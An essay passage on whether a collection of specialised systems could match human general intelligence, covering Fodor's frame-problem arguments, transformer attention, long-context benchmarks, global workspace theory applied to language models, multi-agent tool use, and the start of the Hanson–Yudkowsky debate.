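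Fodor thought that deciding what to believe is like scientific discovery on a smaller scale and shares two of its features. One is that it is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," he wrote. Astronomers' calculations of a solar eclipse in 763 BC, for example, help historians date the reigns of Assyrian kings.

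The other feature is that it is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well the evidence supports a claim depends on the whole body of a person's beliefs. If your keys are missing, you may have left them at work, or a burglar may have taken them and nothing else. You prefer the story that is simpler and upsets fewer of your other beliefs, and you can't tell which that is by examining the two stories on their own. If burglars have taken keys from three of your neighbours this month, the burglar story may become the better one.

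In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mind's central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system, which can't use information from the rest of the mind, can't do anything isotropic or Quinean.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore the central systems aren't modules.

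This is a good argument if "module" has Fodor's strict sense. It requires only that people often draw on knowledge that an encapsulated system would lack, which is hard to deny even if ordinary thinking doesn't range as widely as science does. The argument doesn't apply to Carruthers's looser modules, because they can take in some outside information.

### From belief to computers

This conclusion is about the parts of the mind. The claim that matters for AI is Fodor's further one, that nobody could explain such thinking in computational terms. He called it the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science": the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it.

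He had two reasons for this in 1983. Scientists usually make progress by isolating a simple part of a system that behaves in the laboratory much as it does in the whole system, and a process that can draw on everything a person knows has no such parts. He also expected such a process to have no distinct brain regions, so that studying the brain would reveal little about thought. That expectation seems to have been wrong, since the multiple-demand network is a fairly distinct set of regions.

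Fodor wrote in his 1983 book that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" in studying thought. Two years later he called the AI methods of the day, including expert systems, "jumped-up habits". Expert systems apply rules that programmers have collected from human experts. His criticism was fair, because an expert system for diagnosing infections could not use the fact that a patient was moving house, even if the move explained why she had stopped taking her tablets.

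In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) Fodor gave a deeper reason. As he understood computers, they change symbols according to the symbols' form, as a pupil can do long division by following rules about digits. The form of a symbol doesn't depend on what surrounds it, but the importance of a thought does. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you mean to sail to Chicago, but not if you mean to drive. A process that used only the form of that thought couldn't determine whether it complicated your plans.

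A program could get round this by examining the thought together with the whole plan. But if the plan might involve any of the person's beliefs, the program would have to examine all of them at once. So Fodor's objection is largely about how much computation this would take.

Suppose someone has only 300 beliefs, and any combination of them might bear on a new claim. Each belief can be either included or left out, which doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that had checked a billion billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

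So nobody could settle a belief by exhaustive checking, whether or not the brain is a computer. People have far more than 300 beliefs and often make up their minds in seconds. They must be doing something less thorough, and a machine might be able to do it too.

### The frame problem and abduction

AI researchers had already run into part of this difficulty. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that for a program to reason logically about actions, they had to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If a robot paints a box, the box stays where it is, the door stays shut and the lamp stays on. With 100 actions and 500 facts, a programmer might need almost 50,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything stays as it was unless an action changes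 it.

Philosophers use the same name for a harder problem, which is how a thinker knows which facts are worth considering. Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagines a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers therefore build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot has just finished proving that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant.

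Compact logic doesn't help these robots. A robot can use the rule that things normally stay the same to assume the walls haven't changed, but the rule doesn't stop it from thinking about the walls.

The same problem arises in *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished it from deduction, which derives what must be true if the premises are true, and from induction, which generalises from cases. In abduction, someone notices something puzzling and supposes whatever would best explain it. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, gives the example of hunters who consider several animals that might have made a scuff mark in the dust and settle on the most plausible. Last night's rain might be relevant, and so might a neighbour's lost dog, but no list drawn up in advance would include everything that could be relevant.

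In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that nobody knows how to program it. He classes machine learning as a form of induction, and argues that deduction, induction and abduction don't reduce to one another. He is right that the three are different as forms of inference, since generalising from scuff marks can't, as a matter of logic, produce the idea of a lost dog.

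His conclusion also needs the doubtful premise that a system which learns by induction can reason only by induction. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit examples, which is induction, yet networks trained on sums have learned to add numbers that weren't among their examples. In that case an inductive procedure produced a system that calculates, and it might also produce one that finds explanations. Language models did choose between explanations in Arthur's experiment with short stories, but someone else had written both. The frame problem is worst when a thinker has to come up with the explanations.

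### Thinking without checking everything

Fodor and Carruthers agree that a computer could settle a person's beliefs in a reasonable time only if something kept it from using most of what that person knows. Fodor thinks that nothing restricts human thought in this way, and infers that our computational theories can't explain it. But Carruthers thinks that the mind is a computer, and infers that thinking must be done by many systems that each use only a little information. He argues that any processor that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would have an unmanageable number of combinations to consider.

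He needs only the weak form of encapsulation for this, which he calls wide-scope encapsulation and in which a system can use some outside information but not all of it.

Richard Samuels found the gap in this reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that a process with access to all the available information can still finish in time, as long as it doesn't use all of it. Similarly, a library visitor can choose from a million books and borrow only three. If Samuels is right, the size of the problem supports neither Carruthers's modules nor Fodor's pessimism.

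The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson (2023) adds that encapsulation isn't enough to make thinking feasible. An encapsulated system with only 300 facts in its private store would still take far too long if it tried every combination of them.

Stored knowledge is useful only if the mind can find what it needs, and the proposals for how it does this are sketchy. Carruthers supposes that people can search memory by content. Someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous can look up their beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things, and check for a conflict, without consulting their beliefs about tax. Specialised systems can also draw conclusions from the claim, and each conclusion can then be used to search memory further.

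To explain when the search ends, he borrows from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of how listeners understand speech. In their view, a listener takes the most obvious interpretation first, sees what follows from it, and stops if the result is informative enough. Otherwise the listener moves on to another interpretation, without ever comparing all of them.

Carruthers builds an account of abduction from these materials. People needed ways to judge what others told them long before they began inventing hypotheses, because some speakers lie. Even children under four reject statements that conflict with what they already believe, such as "fish live in trees". Once people could make up new sentences and say them silently to themselves, they could check their own ideas in the same way. The preference for interpretations that are easy to process and informative would then become a preference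 for explanations that are simple and cover a lot.

That last step is weak. A familiar idea can be easy to process even when a less familiar one is simpler, which is why people found it natural to think that heavy things fall faster. The search by content will also find a belief that directly contradicts a claim, but it may well miss a contradiction that follows only from three unrelated beliefs combined.

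Perhaps people miss those contradictions as well. Many have held two beliefs for years before noticing that they conflict. The psychologist John Morton writes in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that he couldn't have the faith in the integrity of his own belief system that Fodor has in his. Carruthers objects to Fodor's use of science as a model for individual thought, because science is public, relies on written records and takes months or centuries, while one person thinks alone for seconds or minutes. The Assyrian eclipse fits his objection, since it took many astronomers and historians to make that connection.

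These doubts weaken Descartes's premise that reason can deal with anything, and they lower the standard for AI. To match human intelligence, a machine doesn't need to find every relevant fact, only to find relevant facts about as well as people do.

The doubts don't remove the problem, though. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny asked which information we are unable to use when we judge other people, and observed that detective stories depend on our skill at using remote facts to decide whether someone is telling the truth. Carruthers answers that a system for understanding other minds can get information from the rest of the mind, and that most detective work consists of physical enquiries, such as examining footprints. But we still need to explain how people seem able to use any particular thing they know, even though they can't use everything at once.

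### A specialised reasoner with general knowledge

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows how this could work. The paper models people's ability to reason about other minds as a programming language called memo, whose basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". It compares memo with SQL, a language for searching databases. Anyone who supplies a table of flats can use SQL to find the ten cheapest within a mile of a railway station, though SQL itself contains no information about flats or stations. Memo contains rules about how people act on their beliefs and desires, and it likewise has to be given the facts of each situation.

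They regard this as wide-scope encapsulation, but define the term more generously than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Their system can draw on any small selection of outside information, so no fact is permanently out of its reach. The system closely resembles Samuels's reader in the library.

In their demonstration, Chandra and colleagues have a language model choose the facts. They gave DeepSeek v4 the manual for memo and asked it to solve problems by writing programs. In one problem, Travis lives in San Diego and decides to visit Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. He looks up which campus it is and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine.

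The problem doesn't mention that Irvine is less than a hundred miles from San Diego. The language model supplied a list of nine campuses and scored how attractive it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each. Irvine got 4, 2 and −2, while Berkeley, at the other end of the state, got 1, 0 and 5. Memo then assumed that Travis usually picks the more attractive option. The probability that he picks option *a* for campus *s* is

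P(*a* | *s*) = e^(β·U(*s*, *a*)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all three options,

where U is the score and β measures how reliably he picks the best one. If we set β to 1 for illustration, the probability that he would fly to Irvine is e⁻² ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e⁻²), or about 0.2%. For Berkeley it is about 98%. Each campus was equally likely at the start, so after Travis buys the plane ticket, the probability of a campus is its own chance of a flight divided by the total for all nine, which is about 3.67. Irvine's probability comes to about 0.06% and Berkeley's to about 27%.

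Asked whether it is quicker to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the language model wrote an ordinary program without memo, because the question doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. So the model seems able to choose which kind of reasoning to use, as well as which facts.

Chandra and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and a few examples can't show how often the language model would overlook something important. Memo couldn't correct such a mistake. If the model had failed to account for one campus being an hour's walk from Travis's house, memo would have calculated correctly from a bad table. The program therefore lets a specialised system use general knowledge, but relies on the language model to solve the frame problem.

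### Whether language models find the relevant facts

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Attention is the operation that lets one part of a text affect another. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of earlier token *j* for token *i* is

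w(*i*, *j*) = e^s(*i*, *j*) ÷ Σₖ e^s(*i*, *k*),

where *s* is the score and the sum runs over all the tokens that token *i* can attend to. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, they get weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. The network adds up the values of those tokens in these proportions and passes the result on. It makes many such comparisons side by side in each layer, and it has dozens of layers, so later ones can combine what earlier ones have brought together.

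This is a good but partial reply to Fodor. Any part of the text can affect any later part, whatever the two are about, so processing is isotropic within the text. The influence of each part also depends on the rest, because the formula divides by a sum that includes every score. A sentence about the wind can get a large weight in a text about sailing to Chicago and a tiny one in a text about driving there. In 2000 Fodor thought neural networks could explain this no better than other computers could. He couldn't see how a belief could be central in one theory and marginal in another if a network's fixed connections determined the belief's influence. A transformer's learned weights are fixed too, but it calculates the attention weights afresh for every text.

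It can do so because it compares pairs of tokens rather than trying every combination. The 300 beliefs have 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations but only 44,850 pairs. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs, which is a lot of arithmetic but routine for modern chips. Some models reduce the arithmetic further. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp (2025) uses a quick calculation to choose which earlier tokens get full attention, so it has access to the whole text but uses only part of it, as Samuels recommended.

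A system that can use any fact may still fail to pick out the right one. If one relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0, the relevant token gets about 60% of the attention weight among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Real networks learn to make sharper distinctions, but the example shows why a faint clue becomes harder to find as a text grows.

Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NoLiMa*. Earlier tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared words with it, which made the sentence easy to find. *NoLiMa* removed the shared words. For example, the hidden sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with the city. GPT-4o got 99% right with about 1,000 tokens of text but 70% with 32,000. At that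 length, most of the 12 models tested scored less than half of what they had on short texts. When the company Chroma tested 18 newer models later that year, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, they also became less reliable as texts got longer, and the decline was steeper when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning.

Models also use facts that they should ignore. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks cut some models' scores by as much as 65%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better, but the mistake illustrates the frame problem in a system that can do the arithmetic.

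Models can combine facts in the text in front of them more easily than facts stored in their weights. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025) trained models on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models failed when they had to answer at once, though they could combine an invented fact with one from their original training. They succeeded when they wrote out the intermediate step, because this put the first fact into the text, where attention could use it. People may have a similar limitation. We often know two things that together answer a question, but don't see the answer until one of them comes to mind.

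Language models can also find connections that people have missed. In late 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used thousands of queries to GPT-5 to look for existing solutions to Paul Erdős's problems, many of which an online database listed as open. They found published solutions to ten of them. This is close to Fodor's picture of science, in which a result in one area settles a question in another. But the mathematicians supplied the question each time, so GPT-5 didn't have to notice, while working on something else, that a paper it had come across solved a problem nobody had mentioned.

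How the models fail in these tests counts against Descartes's explanation of why machines fail. A machine that lacked the right arrangement for connecting an opera house with Dresden would fail at any length of text. GPT-4o almost always made the connection in a short text and missed it more often as the text grew, as we would expect of a general search method that gets worse when there is more to search.

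## The argument that a collection of specialists would be enough

Descartes thought that no machine could have enough separate arrangements of parts to match human reason. People who think that the mind is itself a collection of specialists, with no general reasoner in charge, can argue the opposite. They say that engineers can build a machine to match each specialist, as they have for chess and arithmetic, and so can match the whole mind. If they are right, we can have human-level AI without anyone working out how to build a general reasoner.

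The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because a whole can do things that its parts can't. A football team whose players were each as good as the world champions' player in the same position might still lose if they had never trained together. So the argument also needs the premise that engineers can get AI specialists to work together as well as the mind's specialists do.

### Minsky's society of mind

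The best-known source for this picture of the mind is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He argued that the mind is made up of many "agents", each too simple to think, and that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". His agents do much smaller jobs than the modules of massive modularity.

One of Marvin Minsky's examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely on agents that see, grasp, move and release. Builder can't see or hold a block and only switches on other agents. Together the agents build the tower, although no single agent has the skill to build one.

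Minsky didn't think that a collection of agents was enough on its own. He discussed the psychologist Jean Piaget's experiment in which an adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one and asks a child whether there is still the same amount. Most five-year-olds say there is now more. Minsky supposed that they already have agents that notice that the water is taller, that it is thinner, and that nobody has added any. In his account, the agent for height determines a young child's answer. An older child has acquired two managers, one for how things look and one for what has happened to them. Height suggests more water and thinness suggests less, so the first manager loses influence and the second gives the right answer.

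In this story the older child has learned nothing new about water, only a better way of managing what both children know. Minsky named this idea Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert, and thought it explained some of the most important steps in mental growth. So Minsky, the best-known defender of the society of mind, thought much of our intelligence lies in how the specialists are organised.

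A more recent argument also depends on how the specialists are organised. In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system that can manipulate symbols has all it needs for general intelligence. In *How the Physical Symbols Systems Hypothesis and the Modularity Hypothesis are Reformulations of each Other*, Skansi infers that if they were right, organised subsystems that each handle certain kinds of symbols could produce general intelligence. Even if we accept this, we know only that some way of organising specialists would work, not what it is or how hard it would be to find.

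### The archipelago of experts

A recent exchange concerns acquired skills rather than parts of the mind. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a stock of skills is not enough for intelligence, using calculators as an example. A calculator contains several clever methods for doing arithmetic, but it can't detect a similarity between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, found that the inverse square law, under which a force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, applies to electric charges as well as gravity, and that sound follows the same pattern. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for explaining more and more with a few basic ideas, which they call "more with less". They call adding a new method for every new problem "more with more".

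Kilov replies that most human thinking would fail this test. His best evidence is a study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980). Participants first read about a general whose army had to capture a fortress. The roads to it had mines that a large force would set off, so he sent small groups down many roads at once. The researchers then asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 3 of 15 people solved the problem in one experiment, and 35–43% did in another.

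Experts have similar trouble applying their skills to unfamiliar tasks. Kilov cites research in which surgeons' years of practice didn't predict how well they did on a surgical simulator. In another study, experimenters changed the rules of bridge, and better players found it harder to adapt. He concludes that an "archipelago of experts", a machine made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles, would be generally intelligent. He thinks that denying this would mean denying that most human achievement takes intelligence.

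His appeal to consistency works for intelligence but not for general intelligence. If Kasparov's chess takes intelligence, a program that recognises and calculates as he does has a claim to some intelligence too. But we think Kasparov is generally intelligent because he can also hold a conversation, write books about politics and learn almost any game we teach him, not because of his chess.

Learning is also a problem for Kilov's account of flexible experts. He says that experts usually only seem flexible, because they have met so many variations that a case that looks new to us is familiar to them. This is plausible for a lot of everyday work. A family doctor with thirty years' experience has probably seen most kinds of rash. But a neurologist who is bad at diagnosing heart patients today could retrain as a cardiologist. Kilov's studies mostly measure how well a skill carries over to a new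 task straight away, rather than how quickly an expert learns that task. An archipelago made up only of finished experts couldn't retrain at all. It might match people's performance on every task its builders had thought of, but it wouldn't match people's ability to learn new ones.

Kilov could add a module that builds new experts when the machine needs them. That module would have to work on any subject, so it would be a general learner, and the machine would no longer be only a collection of specialists.

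Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a case of one idea applying across several fields, but suggests that scientists who make several such discoveries may just be lucky. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, he says, about ten will get fifteen or more heads. The correct figure is about 200, which helps his case because it makes such luck more common. But a study he cites by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) counts against the comparison. They found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers, which is the result Kilov uses. They also found that scientists differ in a factor that affects the influence of all their papers and stays constant throughout their careers. So luck decides which of a scientist's papers does best, but it doesn't explain all the differences between scientists.

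In the tumour study, when the experimenters said that the story about the general might help, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76% in another found at least part of the solution. Without a hint, most people didn't think to use the story, even though they knew it and could apply it. A machine made of specialists would also need a way to recognise which knowledge is relevant to a problem.

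### Why the specialists need to be combined

Suppose a woman with diabetes is flying from London to Tokyo and asks when she should take her insulin. One specialist knows about insulin, another about time zones and a third about airline meals. Each might answer every question in its own field correctly, but she could still get a bad answer if nothing connected her mealtimes with her dose.

Nobody could build a specialist for every combination of subjects. Engineers could build one for a particular pair, such as insulin and air travel, but a million specialties form about 500 billion pairs, and many problems require three or four kinds of knowledge.

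A general reasoner could solve this problem by choosing the right specialists and combining their answers, but engineers would have to build the general reasoner they hoped to do without. Fixed managers like Minsky's need no general reasoner, but they help only with combinations that come up often enough for a manager to develop. Psychologists have therefore looked for a way for any specialist to work with any other without one being in charge. Two main candidates are language and a shared workspace.

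### Language as the means of combination

Carruthers's evidence that language combines specialists comes from the experiments on disoriented people. These grew out of Ken Cheng's (1986) work on rats looking for food in a rectangular box. Disoriented rats often went to the corner diagonally opposite the right one, which has the same shape, even when they could have used other features of the box to tell the corners apart.

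Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke (1994), in *A Geometric Process for Spatial Reorientation in Young Children*, tried a similar task with children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child saw someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room about four feet by six. An adult then covered the child's eyes and turned the child around until they lost all sense of direction. When all four walls were white, the children searched the correct corner and the opposite one about equally, which is the best anyone could do. They did the same when one wall was blue, but college students usually went to the correct corner in that case.

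In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (1999), Hermer-Vazquez (formerly Hermer), Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested whether adults need language to do this. Adults who repeated a recorded passage aloud as they listened to it did no better than the toddlers, searching the opposite corner about as often as the correct one. Clapping along to a rhythm didn't have this effect, though the experimenters had found it at least as demanding.

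Carruthers argues that adults need a sentence such as "it's to the left of the blue wall", which they can't form while repeating other words. If this were how people combine what their specialists know, it would be encouraging for AI, since current models are good at language.

Later experiments undermined this explanation. Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe (2002) found that young children ignored the coloured wall in the small room but used it in a room with four times the floor area. Valeria Sovrano and colleagues (2002) found that a species of small fish can also use a blue wall together with the shape of a tank, though fish have no language. Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe reran the adult experiment in *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?* (2008). Repeating speech caused the mistake only when the instructions hadn't made clear what the task would be. A spatial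 task without words interfered at least as much, and neither task interfered in a larger room.

Language may still help. Deaf people in Nicaragua have created a new sign language since the 1970s, and its older users sign left and right less consistently than its younger users. Jennie Pyers and colleagues (2010) found that the older signers were worse at finding a hidden object after they had lost their bearings. But the result would be the same if language only aided memory or attention, and the fish show that language isn't necessary.

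The example of the fish doesn't solve the problem of the woman flying to Tokyo, though. Animals have always had to find their way using both shapes and colours, so evolution has had plenty of time to connect the two, but none to connect insulin with time zones. We still need to explain how people combine things that nobody has combined before.

### A shared workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a more general answer in 1988, called global workspace theory. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a version of it for the brain. In their account (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026), many specialised processors work at the same time and largely on their own. At any moment, one piece of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors, and any that can use it do. In their view, being conscious of something is simply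 having it in this workspace.

Suppose the question about insulin enters the woman's workspace. The processor that handles time zones responds that Tokyo is eight or nine hours ahead. If this response beats the others, it enters the workspace next, where the processor that handles insulin can use it. The processors combine their information by taking turns, and none of them has to contain the others' information.

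The workspace holds very little, which explains some of our limitations. People counting basketball passes in a video can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players. When an image is only just visible, the same image sometimes causes a brief response in a few specialised areas and sometimes, after about a quarter of a second, a sudden and sustained response across much of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache call this widespread response ignition, and take it to show that the image has entered the workspace.

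According to Dehaene and Naccache, the brain cells that do the broadcasting are densest in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in part of the temporal lobes. The multiple-demand network, which people rely on for unfamiliar problems, is in much the same frontal and parietal areas. Perhaps this network is less like a master reasoner than a meeting place for specialists, though its location alone isn't enough to tell.

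Murray Shanahan and Baars used the theory to answer Fodor in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005). They argued that the workspace broadcasts a question and every specialist checks at the same time whether it has something to contribute, so no single process has to work out which of the things a person knows are relevant. If a million specialists each needed a tenth of a second, checking them one after another would take about 28 hours, but checking them all at once could take a tenth of a second.

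This is a good answer to the worry about time, but it assumes that each specialist can recognise when something is relevant to it, which may be the hardest part. The people who had read about the general had the question about the tumour in mind, yet whatever part of their minds stored the story didn't respond. The theory predicts failures like this but doesn't explain how they differ from successes. It is also unclear how the right response is selected over thousands of others. The specialists would therefore need to judge relevance well as a group, even if none of them was a general reasoner.

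### A workspace-like structure in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a global workspace had developed in their Claude models without anyone designing it. They looked for the concepts that a model could talk about, whether or not it did.

A transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and changes. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to these numbers would affect the numbers in the final layer. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

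J = the average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the list of numbers for a token at the layer the researchers are examining, and h_final is the list for the same token or a later one at the final layer. The model already has a fixed way of turning h_final into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Combining this with J gives a pattern of activity for each word that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The researchers averaged over many texts to find what a pattern makes the model likely to say in general, rather than in one text. They could then list the words whose patterns were most active and replace one word's pattern with another's.

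For example, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern was active in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the corresponding answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

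The researchers also tested whether different parts of the model use the same pattern. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" as it answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the right ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

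Other abilities didn't depend on these patterns. After a model had read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns throughout the middle layers, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its score on questions that needed several unwritten steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. Its school mathematics suffered less if it wrote out its working.

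The workspace also seems small. When a model read a list of unrelated words, about six were active at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

These results count against Kilov's claim that language models are already vast collections of specialised patterns, at least if he means isolated patterns. He says the islands in his archipelago would share no representations, but the parts of the model that recall capitals and currencies seem to share a representation of the country.

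The study doesn't show that the model is a collection of specialists connected by a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of "clearly encapsulated modules". Dehaene and Naccache go further, writing that a distinction between such modules and a workspace appears with training. The model also broadcasts information from earlier layers to later ones in a single pass, whereas in the theory, the brain keeps information circulating. When the researchers gave a model a blend of two country names, they found signs of ignition, since the middle layers mostly settled on one country. But they don't claim that this is the sharp competition the theory describes in the brain.

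The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the researchers reduced the theory to what a system can report and left out features that language models lack, such as modules. He thinks it unsurprising that information a model can report is also useful for reasoning. He is right that this isn't the full theory, but the results could have turned out differently. When the researchers split a model's representation of a concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a much larger remainder, replacing the word patterns changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with only 28% for replacing the remainder.

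Hoel also points to an early analysis of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It didn't find the sharp division into early, workspace and final layers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, but he warns that it wasn't an exact replication. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports replicating the main claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but its author doubts that every detail will hold for other models. The evidence for a shared store for intermediate steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact structure or its resemblance to the brain.

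The same review suggests why such a store would develop. It doesn't matter which pattern represents "basketball", as long as every part of the network that produces or uses the concept has the same one. Training can produce this agreement because it adjusts all the parts together. Specialists that different teams had built separately would have no such common code, and would have to exchange information in some other way.

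### Cooperating models and tools

Engineers already connect separate systems, and mostly do so through text. A language model can write a request to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and read the reply. It can also divide a job among several agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. (Mixture-of-experts networks, despite their name, divide the work within a single model.)

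Tools can help a model a lot. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model scored 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 53.1% with them. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, the model scored 84.0% as a single agent and 86.8% with several agents working together.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a much bigger benefit from cooperation for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. One agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp, while a main agent that could set up to 100 helpers scored 78.4%. But a single agent reached 74.9% when the software cleared old search results out of the text it had to read, so about four-fifths of the improvement didn't require helpers. Cooperation may have worked largely because it gave each agent less to read at once.

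Cooperation can also make performance worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and a similar amount of computation. On a financial analysis task whose parts the agents could do separately, a team with one agent in charge did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task set in the game *Minecraft*, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Errors also multiplied much more when agents worked independently than when one agent checked the others' work. More recent models may cooperate better, but these results fit the objection that combining specialists is itself a problem.

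The agents in these teams aren't really specialists. Kimi's helpers are copies of the same model with different instructions, and any of them could have done another's job. The true specialists are tools such as calculators and chess engines, each of which does one kind of thing better than any person. In current systems, a general model decides which tool to use, puts the request in the right form and checks whether the answer makes sense. Anyone who thinks specialists alone would be enough has to explain what would do this job instead.

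## The argument that many specialised parts are harder to reproduce

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that a mind made of many specialised parts is harder to reproduce. If evolution built hundreds of separate devices over many millions of years, and human intelligence consists of nothing more than those devices, then no single discovery will give us a machine that matches people. Engineers would have to find out what each device does and build a replacement for it, and building the one for recognising faces would teach them little about the one for grammar.

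The argument assumes that engineers must rebuild the mind's specialised parts more or less one at a time. The rival view is that the brain runs one general learning method that produces these parts from experience, so engineers would only need to find that method. Both sides can accept that an adult's mind contains many specialised parts. They disagree about how those parts arise, and the arguments from evolution don't settle that.

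### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a version of this question on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in person in 2011, and the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so fast that it becomes far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours. Whether this could happen depends partly on what intelligence consists of.

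Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights. He guessed that about ten such insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. His favourite evidence was that people quickly outcompeted animals that had been hunting and foraging for millions of years longer.

Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, an enormous stock of knowledge, habits and small innovations. He asked his audience to imagine people with somewhat better brains, alone in a forest without anything our ancestors had learned. He expected the rest of us to outcompete them easily.

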